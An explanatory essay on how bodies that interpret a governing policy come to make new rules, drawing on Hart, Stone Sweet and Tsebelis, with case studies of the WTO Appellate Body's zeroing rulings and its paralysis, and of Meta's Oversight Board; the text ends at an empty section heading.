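# How internal review bodies that interpret a governing policy come to make new policy

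## What separates interpreting a policy from changing it

Many organisations give the power to write a policy to one group and the work of applying it to another. Governments sign a trade treaty and leave disputes under it to a standing panel. A company publishes rules on what its users may post, and a board decides which posts break them. Hospital committees apply research-ethics regulations to each proposed study, and some AI developers have staff groups that decide whether a new model has triggered the company's safety policy. The group that applies the text usually has no authority to change it. But it still has to decide cases that the text does not settle, and its decisions can come to work as rules that nobody adopted. Legal philosophers have studied how this happens in courts, and political scientists have built general theories and small mathematical models of it.

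In an invented example, the trustees of a city archive that holds old manuscripts adopt a one-page reading-room policy in 1995. It includes the line "Readers may not use cameras." Only the trustees can amend the policy, by a vote at their annual meeting. A panel of three archivists hears complaints about how the desk staff apply it. In 2009 a reader photographs a letter with her phone and complains when the staff stop her. The panel rules in her favor, writing that the trustees banned cameras to protect ink from flash and that her flash was off. Two years later another reader brings a hand-held scanner, which passes a bright lamp over the page. Few people would call it a camera, but the panel cites the phone ruling and forbids the scanner because it throws light on the document. From then on the desk staff enforce a rule against artificial light, which they apply to tablets, lamps and illuminated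 magnifiers, although the written policy still says "Readers may not use cameras."

The page is the *governing policy*, the written text that a body must apply. The panel is the *interpreting body*, which decides what the governing policy requires in a particular case. The trustees are the *rule-maker*, because they have the formal power to adopt or amend the text. The phone exposed a *gap*, a case that the text does not settle because it omits the subject, is vague or contradicts itself. The phone ruling became a *precedent* when the panel relied on it in the scanner case. Precedents are earlier decisions that later decision-makers follow, whether or not they have to. If the trustees had voted to ban phones, that would have been an *override*, in which the rule-maker cancels or replaces an interpretation. The change from "no cameras" to "no light" is *interpretive drift*, in which successive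 readings change what a policy requires in practice while its text stays the same. If the trustees had sat as the panel themselves, lawyers would call this *self-interpretation*, in which the author of a rule also decides what it means.

### Why gaps cannot be drafted away

Better drafting looks like the obvious remedy. The trustees could have banned "any device that records an image". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, explained why this only moves the problem. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but people can argue about bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates. Hart used the term *open texture* for this: however smoothly a general rule works over ordinary cases, there will be some point at which its application is indeterminate. (The term comes from the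 philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had other problems in view, and Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against stretching Hart's legal idea to cover them.)

Hart traced the problem to rule-makers' ignorance of the future as well as to language. Because they cannot foresee every combination of facts, their aims are unsettled too. The people who ban vehicles from the park have decided that quiet matters more than motor-cars, but have not considered whether it matters more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars. When the first toy car arrives, somebody has to choose between quiet and the children's pleasure, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite. An interpreter therefore cannot always recover what the rule-maker wanted. In 1995, for example, the archive's trustees had no view on phone cameras.

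Rules about how to interpret do not close the gap either. Hart thought they could narrow it, but they too are written in general words and need interpreting. A rule-maker can also fix the meaning of a word by choosing features of the plain case and treating them as decisive whatever the consequences. If "camera" means anything with a lens and an image sensor, the desk staff can apply the rule without using judgment, but they have to turn away a reader with poor sight who uses an electronic magnifier. Hart granted that fixing meanings this way makes decisions more predictable, but it means people decide future cases before they know what those cases involve.

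Policies leave more open on some subjects than on others. A rule against killing needs few exceptions, since very little outweighs the protection of life. A duty to charge a "fair rate" or to run a "safe system of work" covers such different situations that a legislature may state only the standard and leave an administrative body to work out the details. A policy is therefore likely to have the most gaps where the facts change quickly and it has to balance several interests.

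According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones, while Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged the idea of a clear case with the example of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether a rule against vehicles in the park excludes it. If Fuller is right without qualification, every application requires a judgment about purpose, and no boundary separates interpreting a policy from making one. But Hart described a plain case modestly, as a familiar one whose classification people generally agree on, and that agreement can be checked. Informed readers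 of the camera rule would have agreed about a flash camera in 1995 and disagreed about a silent phone in 2009. A boundary based on agreement therefore remains despite Fuller's example, though it can move as agreement changes.

### How a ruling turns into a rule

Open texture explains why an interpreting body has to choose, but not why anyone should treat the choice as binding afterwards. *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance*, by the political scientist Stone Sweet (1999), describes a cycle that explains why they should.

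The process starts when two parties under a shared rule disagree about what it means. If they cannot settle the dispute themselves, they may take it to a third party, provided each expects this to do them less harm than breaking off relations or trying to force the other to give in. Each accepts the risk of losing this dispute because they expect to win some later ones.

The third party then has to give a ruling, which is difficult because people bring it disputes thinking it neutral, and it must often declare one of them the loser. Stone Sweet described two ways of coping. The third party can look for an outcome that both sides will tolerate, if there is one, and it can justify the outcome by a rule that existed before the dispute. A ruling justified this way settles a past event between named people ("This reader may keep her photographs") and also states a rule that covers everybody from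 now on ("Devices that throw no light are allowed").

Next, people come to rely on the reasons given for the ruling. The ruling makes it clear that nobody could have known the exact rule when the dispute began, which damages the third party's reputation for neutrality. Precedent partly repairs that damage. By promising to treat like cases alike, the third party admits that its rulings make rules, but it also limits its own freedom in later cases. People outside the dispute can then plan around the reasons, so readers arrive at the archive with their camera flash already off.

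People then argue new disputes in terms of the reasons given in earlier rulings. The reader with the scanner argues with the desk staff about light, and hardly at all about whether a scanner is a camera. Each further round adds detail, and the rulings cover more conduct.

The cycle runs only if the parties believe that they are better off with the third party than without it, and the third party understands that its decisions carry weight as precedent. It can therefore stop if disputants keep their quarrels to themselves, losers refuse to comply, or the third party rules without giving reasons. Stone Sweet also allowed for communities whose members share most norms and deal with each other face to face. In these communities, a third party tends to repeat the existing norms and seldom remakes them. He cited ranchers in Shasta County who settle quarrels over stray cattle by neighbourly custom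 and ignore the law on the subject. A small committee that serves nearby colleagues may resemble the ranchers more than it resembles a court. Many internal review bodies also hear from a single applicant asking for permission, with no opposing party. The cycle can still run there, but it depends more on applicants and staff who remember earlier answers and plan by them.

Following a precedent also requires judgment. Hart pointed out that a later court can narrow an earlier ruling by finding a relevant difference in the new case, or widen it by dropping a restriction it thinks unnecessary. The archive's panel widened its ruling when it turned a permission for phones without flash into a ban on anything with a lamp. Yet Hart also observed that English courts, working this way, had produced a large body of rules as determinate as any statute.

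### When the reading stays put and the world moves

A policy's effect can also change without any new reading of the text. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, distinguishes four kinds of slow change. Two involve new rules. In *displacement*, people replace the old rules, and in *layering*, they add new ones on top of the old or alongside them. The other two leave the text unchanged. In *drift*, people go on applying the rules as before, but the rules have a different impact because circumstances have changed. In *conversion*, people interpret and apply the old rules in a new way. Interpretive drift, as defined above, is what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, not what they call drift.

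Their example of drift is Japan's electoral map. People moved to the cities, but the ruling Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats to match, so rural votes came to count for more even though the formal rules had not changed. Their example of reinterpretation comes from Robert Lieberman's study of American employment law. Congress created a deliberately weak equal-opportunity commission in 1964. Officials and civil rights groups then brought cases to the courts, and expansive readings of the statute turned it into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

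The archive could have gone through drift in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. If the panel had always held that a phone is a camera, the rule that inconvenienced a few people with photographic equipment in 1995 would have affected nearly every reader by 2015. The trustees would have had no ruling to override, and any complaint would belong with them for leaving an old text in place. With the "no light" rule, someone complaining can identify particular decisions and the people who made them. Real cases often combine drift with change through interpretation, since a change in circumstances exposes the gap that an interpreting body then fills.

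### A test for a new rule

A ruling has made a new rule when it decides future cases that the text left open, later decision-makers follow it, and it did not go through the amendment procedure.

The phone ruling made a new rule because informed readers of the policy could have disagreed about phones beforehand, the panel and the desk staff both used the ruling later, and the trustees never voted on it. The panel would not have made a rule if it had merely confirmed that a reader may not use a flash camera, because the text already settled that. Letting one reader keep her photographs out of kindness, without giving reasons or following the decision later, would only have been an exception.

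Each part of the test can be hard to apply. People can disagree about whether the text left a case open, and an interpreting body has a motive to present its choice as something it found in the text. Hart noted that English courts often denied any creative role and said they were only looking for the legislature's intention. The state of opinion before a ruling is therefore better evidence than the ruling's own wording. Nobody can be certain on the day of a ruling that it has created a rule, because that depends on whether later decision-makers follow it. The amendment condition needs care where the policy delegates the power to fill in details. If the trustees had written "no cameras or other devices that the panel may specify", a list from the panel would be rule-making that the trustees had delegated to it.

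If the panel allowed flash photography, it would contradict the policy's plain text, and any reader could see that it had changed the policy. The test is for less visible changes that a defender can honestly describe as interpretation.

### When a rule-maker will overrule

Stone Sweet's cycle does not specify precisely when the rule-maker will step in. Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, similarly found the self-reinforcing "loop" in a study by Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz plausible but vague. They draw instead on a family of models in which an interpreter can adopt any reading that the rule-maker is unable or unwilling to reverse. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan used such a model in *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (1990). Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*,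 generalized it to anyone whose agreement a change requires, whom he called a veto player.

In this example, a panel chooses a number from a ten-point scale to set how much copying readers may do, with low numbers allowing very little. Three trustees prefer 2, 5 and 8, and each likes a number less the further it is from their own. The panel's choice takes effect, but the trustees can then replace it with any other number if enough of them agree.

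Suppose first that all three trustees must agree to override a ruling. If the panel rules 6, the trustee at 8 refuses anything lower and the other two refuse anything higher, so the ruling stands. Any ruling from 2 to 8 stands, because any change would make the trustee at 2 or the trustee at 8 worse off. A ruling of 9 would be overridden, since all three prefer 8. The trustee at 5 doesn't affect this range, and Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The range would stay the same if that trustee resigned, but it would shrink to 2 to 5 if the trustee at 8 resigned.

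Now suppose that two votes are enough. The trustees at 2 and 5 would replace a ruling of 6 with 5, and the trustees at 5 and 8 would do the same to a ruling of 4. Only a ruling of 5 would stand, because no two of the three trustees want to move it in the same direction. On a single scale, then, a body that decides by majority behaves like a single rule-maker who shares the middle member's preference. When a dispute has several dimensions, the match is only approximate, though Tsebelis argues that it improves as the number of voters grows.

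| Who must agree to an override | Rulings that stand |
|---|---|
| All three trustees (2, 5 and 8) | Any from 2 to 8 |
| Any two of the three | Only 5 |
| One rule-maker at 5 | Only 5 |
| One rule-maker at 5 who acts only for a gain of more than one point | Any from 4 to 6 |

A ruling also changes the starting point for later amendments, so it can lock in a policy that the trustees would not have adopted themselves. Suppose the desk staff used to allow 3, and the trustees need unanimity to amend the policy. They could not have moved it to 7, because the trustee at 2 would have voted no. If the panel rules 7, they cannot move it back to 3, because the trustee at 8 will vote no.

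The best-known illustration comes from European law. According to Tsebelis and Garrett, national governments could veto European legislation for most of the period from 1958 to 1987, and the European Court of Justice used the resulting freedom to advance integration. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, with a threshold of roughly five-sevenths of the weighted votes. This reduced the Court's freedom to interpret ordinary legislation, but not its freedom to interpret the treaties, which governments could revise only by unanimity. The history fits the model well, but it covers only one court, and much else changed in Europe in those years. For comparative support, Tsebelis and Garrett cite Cooter and Ginsburg's *Comparative judicial discretion* (1996), which empirically tests economic models of how much latitude judges have.

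Tsebelis cites the American Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and reproductive rights as examples of a court stepping in where legislation is hard to pass. These examples are less apt than they seem, because the Court based the decisions on the Constitution, which Congress cannot amend by ordinary statute. Their protection therefore did not depend on the number of veto players over ordinary laws. The decisions do support Tsebelis's related point that a court can sometimes choose whether to base a decision on a statute or on the constitution, and so choose how hard it will be to overrule.

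The result depends on the model's assumptions as much as on the arithmetic. The model assumes that the rule-maker notices and understands the ruling. Tsebelis and Garrett consider this safe for governments watching a court, but it is less safe for trustees who meet once a year. It also assumes that overriding a ruling is no burden, and the last row of the table shows that even a small burden gives the interpreter some discretion. Preferences are assumed to stay fixed, whereas Mahoney and Thelen expect them to shift as the meaning of a rule shifts. The panel can pick any number, even though the text may have a core meaning that limits its choice. Finally, the model treats an override as the end of the matter, although the same body will interpret whatever new text the rule-maker writes. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* argues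 that Congress acts strategically when it considers an override, and reports that only a handful of studies have examined how legislators anticipate review by the Court.

Tsebelis argues that more vetoes give the interpreter more freedom, while Mahoney and Thelen connect reinterpretation with *weak* vetoes, because a strong veto player can block a new reading as well as a new text. Both can be right, since they place the veto at different points. If each trustee can veto an amendment, the panel can rule anywhere between 2 and 8 without being reversed. If each trustee can veto a ruling before it takes effect, and current practice already lies between 2 and 8, the panel cannot change that practice at all. One therefore has to find out whether an institution's vetoes apply to the ruling or to its reversal, as well as how many there are.

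### Whether interpreters should fill gaps

The strongest reason to let interpreting bodies make new policy is that they know more than the drafters did. The panel in 2009 had a phone and a complaint to examine, which the trustees in 1995 did not. Hart held that every legal system has to balance the need for rules that people can safely apply to themselves without asking anyone against the need to leave some questions open until a concrete case has shown what is at stake. Amendment is also slow, and a vote next spring does little for a reader who needs a letter this week. If the interpreting body declines to rule, the desk staff will make the choice instead, case by case and without writing anything down.

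But the person in the first case learns the standard only after acting, whereas a rule-maker can announce a rule to everyone in advance. Stone Sweet considers rule-making by third parties socially useful but relatively inefficient, because it goes case by case. For example, the archive's panel had no occasion to think about lamps until somebody brought one in.

A deeper objection, which Hart quotes from Bishop Hoadly, is that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote them. Hart answered with a comparison to cricket. An official scorer's rulings are final, but they can still be wrong, because the scoring rule has a settled core that the scorer has a duty to apply. The game turns into a different one, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", only if plain errors become frequent and the players put up with them. This answer is good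 for the core of a rule but weaker for the gaps, where there is no settled meaning for the interpreter to get wrong. Hart accepted that courts have a far wider power to create law than any scorer has.

Hart also argued that an interpreter's power can gain authority after the fact, from success. Before the English case of *Rex v. Taylor*, it seemed open whether the Court of Criminal Appeal could depart from its own precedents where a person's liberty was at stake. The court ruled that it could, and later courts followed the ruling as law. An interpreting body can thus enlarge its own role in the same way it fills any other gap, and the rule-maker may learn of it only when the practice is established. That danger is tolerable where a majority or a single rule-maker can easily reverse a ruling and hears about it in time. The case for leaving gaps to the interpreter is much weaker where reversal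 needs everyone's consent, since a single member of the rule-making body who likes a ruling can keep it in place.

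## The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave an interpreting body nearly that much protection. Governments founded the WTO in 1995 to oversee a set of trade agreements and settle disputes about them. The agreements are the governing policy, and the WTO's members, now 166, are the rule-maker when they act together. The Appellate Body, a tribunal with seven seats that heard appeals in groups of three, made the final decision in disputes over what the agreements meant. It stopped working in December 2019 because the United States refused to let the other members fill its empty seats.

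### Rulings that took effect by themselves

A dispute starts when one member complains that another has broken the agreements. If talks fail, a panel establishes the facts and rules on the law. Either side could then appeal, but only on points of law. The Appellate Body could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. Its report went to the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all the members, which adopted it unless every member agreed not to. Adoption was automatic in practice, because blocking a report required the winner's agreement. If the loser did not comply, the committee could authorize the winner to retaliate, typically with higher tariffs.

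The negotiators limited this power in the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement on procedure. Under its Article 3.2, rulings cannot "add to or diminish the rights and obligations" that members accepted. But under the same article, adjudicators are also meant to clarify the existing provisions and provide "security and predictability". These instructions conflict wherever the text leaves a gap.

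The members also kept the "exclusive authority to adopt interpretations" of the agreements, under Article IX:2 of the treaty that founded the WTO. An interpretation needs the votes of three-fourths of the members, currently 125 of 166. For most of the trade agreements, it also needs a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement. Zhou and Gao (2019) point out in *‘Overreaching’ or ‘Overreacting’?* that members can defeat an interpretation by staying away, and that some formal amendments need only two-thirds.

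The members appear never to have used their power to adopt interpretations under Article IX:2. They came closest in Doha in 2001, when ministers declared that the "reasonable interval" a government must allow before a new technical regulation takes effect normally means at least six months. In a 2012 case about clove cigarettes, the Appellate Body held that this declaration was not an Article IX:2 interpretation, because it had no evidence that a council had recommended it. It still gave effect to the declaration, treating it as a later agreement among the members about what their text meant. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) objected to that reasoning in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020).

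### How zeroing became forbidden

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its fair price, which is usually the price in the exporter's home market. If dumping injures a domestic industry, the importing country may charge an extra duty up to the margin of dumping, the gap between the two prices. The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement sets out how to calculate the margin, but it does not mention zeroing.

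Suppose the fair price is 100 and an exporter makes two sales, one at 90 and one at 110. The first sale is 10 below the fair price and the second is 10 above it, so the average margin is 0 and there is no dumping to offset. An investigator who uses zeroing counts the second margin as zero. The margins then add up to 10 on sales worth 200, and the exporter faces a duty of 5%. If the exporter makes a third sale at 130, its average price rises to 110, which is above the fair price, but zeroing still produces a margin of 10 on sales worth 330, or about 3%.

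USTR calls zeroing a common-sense way to measure the dumping that injures an industry. The argument is that a domestic producer who loses a customer to the sale at 90 is not helped by the sale at 110. Opponents reply that zeroing can find dumping by a firm that on average charges the fair price or more. The two sides disagree about whether each sale has its own margin of dumping or only the exporter's product as a whole has one, and the agreement does not explicitly say which.

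The first ruling stayed close to the text. Article 2.4.2 allows officials to compare the average fair price with an average of "all comparable export transactions" during the investigation that precedes a duty. In a case about Indian bed linen, European officials had calculated an average for each model and zeroed the models that sold above the fair price. The Appellate Body ruled in 2001 that this method did not take full account of all the transactions. In 2004 it applied the same reasoning to an American investigation of Canadian lumber.

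American officials also used zeroing in annual reviews, where they work out the duty actually owed on the past year's imports. Article 2.4.2 refers to "the investigation phase", so its words about all transactions did not obviously apply to these reviews. In cases that the European Communities and Japan brought, the Appellate Body relied instead on other provisions, including one that bars duties above the margin of dumping. It reasoned that the margin belongs to the product as a whole, so officials have to count every sale. By January 2007 it had forbidden zeroing in reviews and in investigations that compare prices sale by sale. USTR complains of "shifting and inconsistent rationales", which fairly describes how the legal basis changed, although different rationales can support the same correct conclusion.

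Panels in the European, Japanese and later Mexican cases all concluded that the agreement allowed zeroing in reviews, and the Appellate Body reversed each of them. The panelists were informed readers with no stake in American duties, so their disagreement with the Appellate Body is good evidence that the text had not settled the matter before these rulings.

The negotiators had also provided for gaps of this kind. Under Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, if a provision has more than one permissible reading, a panel must accept a national authority's action that rests on one of them. The Appellate Body avoided this result by concluding that the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation left only one permissible reading. That conclusion could be right even if several panels disagreed, since they could all have made the same mistake. But if an interpreter always finds only one permissible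 reading, the rule for multiple readings never applies.

The rulings changed what governments did, even though the members had not amended the agreement. The US Department of Commerce stopped zeroing in average-to-average investigations in 2007 and generally stopped in reviews in 2012. It kept the method for suspected "targeted" dumping, in which an exporter cuts prices only for certain buyers, regions or periods, but the Appellate Body ruled against that too in 2016.

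### "Cogent reasons"

In 1996 the Appellate Body had said that later panels should take adopted panel reports into account where relevant, but stressed that these reports bound only the parties to the dispute. Using this freedom, the panel in the Mexican stainless steel case acknowledged the earlier rulings against zeroing in reviews, explained why it disagreed, and decided the other way.

On appeal in 2008, the Appellate Body reversed the panel and criticized it for departing from settled case law. It held that an adjudicator should answer the same legal question the same way in later cases unless it has "cogent reasons" not to. It based this on the goal of security and predictability in Article 3.2, but did not define "cogent reasons".

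USTR objects that the phrase appears in no WTO agreement, and that members had reserved for themselves the power to make binding interpretations. A case can now fix the rights of a government that took no part in it. USTR adds that precedent weakens negotiation, because a member that can win an interpretation through litigation has less reason to bargain for it. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) still objects to interpretations that depart from the text and then serve as precedent.

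The doctrine was less new than this suggests. Panels knew that the Appellate Body would probably reverse them if they contradicted it, so they already had reason to follow it. Stone Sweet's cycle also gives reason to expect precedent here, and exporters need to know how officials will calculate next year's duties. The 2008 ruling added an obligation. A panel could previously disagree openly and let the Appellate Body answer its reasons, but after the ruling a panel that disagreed was failing in its duty. This obligation was a new rule by the test set out earlier, since the text left the force of past reports open, later panels followed the ruling, and no member voted on it.

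Panels still sometimes departed from the Appellate Body's rulings. In April 2019, one allowed a form of zeroing in another case about Canadian lumber. Zhou and Gao call this a "bold deviation" that harmed predictability, and they note that Canada and other opponents of zeroing could accuse the panel of overreach in turn. Canada appealed in June 2019, six months before the Appellate Body lost its quorum.

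### Which of the American charges hold up

The Office of the US Trade Representative published its report in February 2020, two months after appeals had stopped. The executive summary lists seven complaints about the Appellate Body's conduct and six about its reading of particular agreements. It also reports that members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, over a quarter of the total, and that by some analyses up to about 90% of those pursued led to a finding against the country.

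The loss rate is poor evidence that the Appellate Body made new rules. Governments choose which complaints to pursue and tend to drop weak ones, so complainants should win most cases against any country. The United States was also a heavy user of the system. It had filed 124 complaints, ahead of the European Union's 114, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

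The charge that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines is true, but it concerns disobeying a rule more than interpreting one. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, an appeal may "in no case" take more than 90 days. From 2011 the Appellate Body routinely exceeded the limit without consulting the parties, and some appeals took more than a year. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a study for the US Congress, report that defenders cite a lack of resources and the practical constraints of international litigation. Those are reasons to ask the members for more time or staff, but they do not make the limit unclear.

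Two other procedural charges do describe rule-making. The Appellate Body wrote itself a working rule that let adjudicators whose terms had ended finish the appeals they had begun, sometimes more than a year later and on full fees. Only WTO members can appoint adjudicators, for at most two terms of four years, but they had also told the Appellate Body to draw up its own working procedures. It was unclear whether finishing a case was a matter of procedure or of appointment, and the Appellate Body decided the question in its own favor. It also held that a panel need not recommend a correction when a government has repealed the offending law during the case, although under the text a panel "shall recommend" one. The exception is sensible, but as USTR points out, a government could repeal a measure, escape the recommendation and bring the measure back.

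The complaints about reviewing facts and giving advisory opinions are weaker. Zhou and Gao accept that the procedural allegations as a group are relatively easy to establish, but cite work by Tania Voon and Alan Yanovich on how hard it is to separate law from fact in an appeal. Gao had argued separately that the charge about advisory opinions lacks foundation. That charge also matters only if later panels treat such opinions as precedent.

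The ban on zeroing is the clearest new rule among the substantive charges. A similar dispute concerns the agreements' restrictions on subsidies from "a government or any public body". USTR reads "public body" to include any entity that a government controls, but the Appellate Body required the entity to have or exercise governmental authority, which excluded some state-owned companies. Both readings fit the text, and the choice between them affects how far countries can act against Chinese subsidies.

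USTR exaggerates when it says that the Appellate Body created an "unforeseen developments" test for emergency tariffs. Those words are in Article XIX of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The later agreement on such tariffs does not repeat them, so the Appellate Body had to decide what the omission meant, and it held that both texts apply.

The cases about technical regulations are harder to classify. In one case, the United States had banned flavored cigarettes but exempted menthol. American firms made menthol cigarettes, while Indonesia was the largest foreign supplier of clove cigarettes, which were banned. The agreement forbids "less favourable" treatment of imports, and the Appellate Body asked whether the harm to imports "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". American officials argued that banning menthol could send millions of smokers into withdrawal,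 straining hospitals, and could create a black market. The Appellate Body found no proof that either would happen while ordinary cigarettes stayed on sale, and ruled against the exemption.

Zhou and Gao, answering earlier versions of the American charges, defend this ruling and similar ones on tuna labels and seal products. They argue that treaty words often have several permissible readings, so legal method alone cannot show whether a tribunal has overreached. They propose asking whether a ruling serves the WTO's purpose, which they take to be restraining protectionism while leaving governments free to pursue other aims. The clove cigarette ruling passes this test because the United States could keep its ban if it treated menthol cigarettes the same way. They suspect that the United States is really complaining because it lost, and note that it implicitly endorsed the ruling against the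 European Union over seals.

That shows some American inconsistency, but the record is mixed. When the United States won the long dispute over its "dolphin-safe" tuna labels in January 2019, it still objected that the test had no basis in the text. Zhou and Gao's criterion, which they say goes beyond the legality of a decision, measures whether the Appellate Body made good rules, so it cannot show that the Appellate Body made none. The clove test filled a gap, and adjudicators applied it in later cases, so it counts as a new rule even if most WTO members would have voted for it. In a 2016 letter quoted by Hart and Murrill, former members of the Appellate Body rightly insisted that a WTO member's disagreement with a decision does not prove that the tribunal exceeded its mandate. But several of the Appellate Body's interpretations had effects that its mandate left to the WTO members.

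### Why nobody used a milder correction

American officials stressed in USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018) that members also keep their right to seek an authoritative interpretation. Finding enough votes to adopt one was difficult.

| Step | What it requires | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting an Appellate Body report | Nothing, unless all members agree to reject it | Nobody, if the winner wants it adopted |
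| Adopting a binding interpretation | Three-fourths of all members | Any 42 of the 166, by opposing it or staying away |
| Filling a seat on the Appellate Body | Consensus | Any single member |

Zhou and Gao consider the three-fourths threshold too high to meet in practice, and the WTO's habit of deciding by consensus makes overruling even harder. Under consensus, any government that gains from a ruling can block an attempt to overturn it, as the model of overruling in the previous section predicts. On zeroing, the United States faced several governments that had sued to end the practice, so it tried to change the text instead. In 2007 the chair of the anti-dumping negotiations circulated a draft that would have allowed zeroing in some calculations, but many members objected, and a revised draft a year later recorded only that members disagreed.

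General limits on the Appellate Body should have been easier to agree on than changes to the law on dumping, because other members shared some of the procedural complaints. During 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, worked out a draft decision that restated the existing limits on appeals, including the deadline and the absence of binding precedent. The United States rejected it, arguing that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had felt free to ignore those limits. The argument has some merit, because the same tribunal would have interpreted the new text, but it also meant that no wording on offer could have satisfied the United States.

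Zhou and Gao suggested easier ways to control the Appellate Body. Two governments in a dispute could agree to leave an unwelcome interpretation out of the report. Negotiators who deliberately chose a vague phrase could bar litigation about it. A party could also ask the WTO's General Council to declare an issue too sensitive for adjudication, which would require only a third of the votes cast. The members adopted none of these proposals before the Appellate Body stopped working.

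The remaining check was appointments, which any single WTO member can block. The United States had contested them for years. According to Hart and Murrill, the Obama administration declined to support a second term for the American member, Jennifer Hillman, in 2011, opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014, and blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang in 2016 over "abstract discussions" in his opinions. WTO members later filled those seats. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued the policy.

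Blocking appointments is a crude substitute for an override. It reversed none of the disputed interpretations, and the reports on zeroing remain adopted. It also removed appeals for every member on every subject, including the many that nobody had complained about.

### Appeals into the void

A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body then cannot adopt the panel's report or authorize retaliation unless the parties agree to treat the report as final. The WTO's director of legal affairs told the Mail & Guardian in September 2026 that there had been 25 of these "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February the United States itself appealed a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act, at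 the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time.

In 2020, China, Brazil, the European Union and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which uses an existing provision on arbitration to hear appeals between governments that have joined. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, invited Indonesia to join and called it a myth that the system had stopped functioning. The newspaper reported 55 new disputes since the paralysis. Other governments agree not to appeal. But the arrangement does not cover disputes with members that have not joined, including the United States.

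Talks on restoring a full system have stalled. In June 2022, ministers set a deadline of 2024, which members missed. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), nobody had reported movement on any part of dispute-settlement reform since December 2024, and the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on WTO reform. The EU (2026) told the June meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body that the work should resume "when the conditions are ripe". Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reported that by the autumn, members had agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028.

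The United States may not want a reformed Appellate Body either. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeats that members never intended dispute settlement to make new rules. Participants in the proceedings told Third World Network, which covers trade from a developing-country perspective, that the United States did not believe a reformed system was viable and had hinted at settling disputes bilaterally.

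On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time that members start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, citing 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which it says the Appellate Body created new rights or obligations. Colombia spoke for 132 members, seven more than are needed to adopt a binding interpretation. That many members could impose a reading they agreed on, but these members want to restore the Appellate Body, and appointments need the agreement of the United States.

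## Meta's Oversight Board

The WTO's members could hardly ever agree to overrule their interpreting body. Meta, the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, needs nobody's agreement to overrule its own. Meta alone writes the Community Standards, the rules on what people may post, so these rules are the governing policy and Meta is the rule-maker. The Oversight Board, a group of outside lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, has interpreted the rules in selected cases since late 2020. (The company itself was called Facebook until October 2021.)

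### What the Board can decide

Users who have lost an appeal within Meta over its decision to remove a post or leave it up can take the case to the Board. Meta can also refer cases, but the Board accepts few of them. Facebook (2021) reported that it had referred 26 decisions by the end of March 2021, of which the Board took three.

Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the Board may interpret Meta's policies "in light of Meta's articulated values" and instruct Meta to allow or remove a post. It has only the powers that the charter expressly defines. It is meant to choose cases that could guide future decisions and policies, and to treat its own earlier decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. The Board's founders thus gave it a doctrine of precedent, which the Appellate Body had to build for itself.

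Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), five members hear a standard case and draft a decision. The whole Board then reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. Meta must follow the decision on the post, but not the Board's more general statements.

| What the Board issues | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|
| A decision on a post | Carry it out within seven days, unless that could break the law |
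| The same decision, as it applies to identical posts in a parallel context | Apply it if Meta judges that it has the technical and operational capacity |
| A recommendation attached to a case | Consider it and answer in public within 60 days |
| A policy advisory opinion, which Meta requests on a general question | Consider it and answer in public within 60 days |

Meta cannot change the Board's powers as easily as it can change the Community Standards. Amending the Board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees who oversee the trust that funds the Board. Meta appoints those trustees, but they may not remove a Board member over a decision about content. The Board's interpretations have no protection, because Meta can rewrite any standard after the Board has interpreted it.

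### Judging Meta's rules by human-rights law

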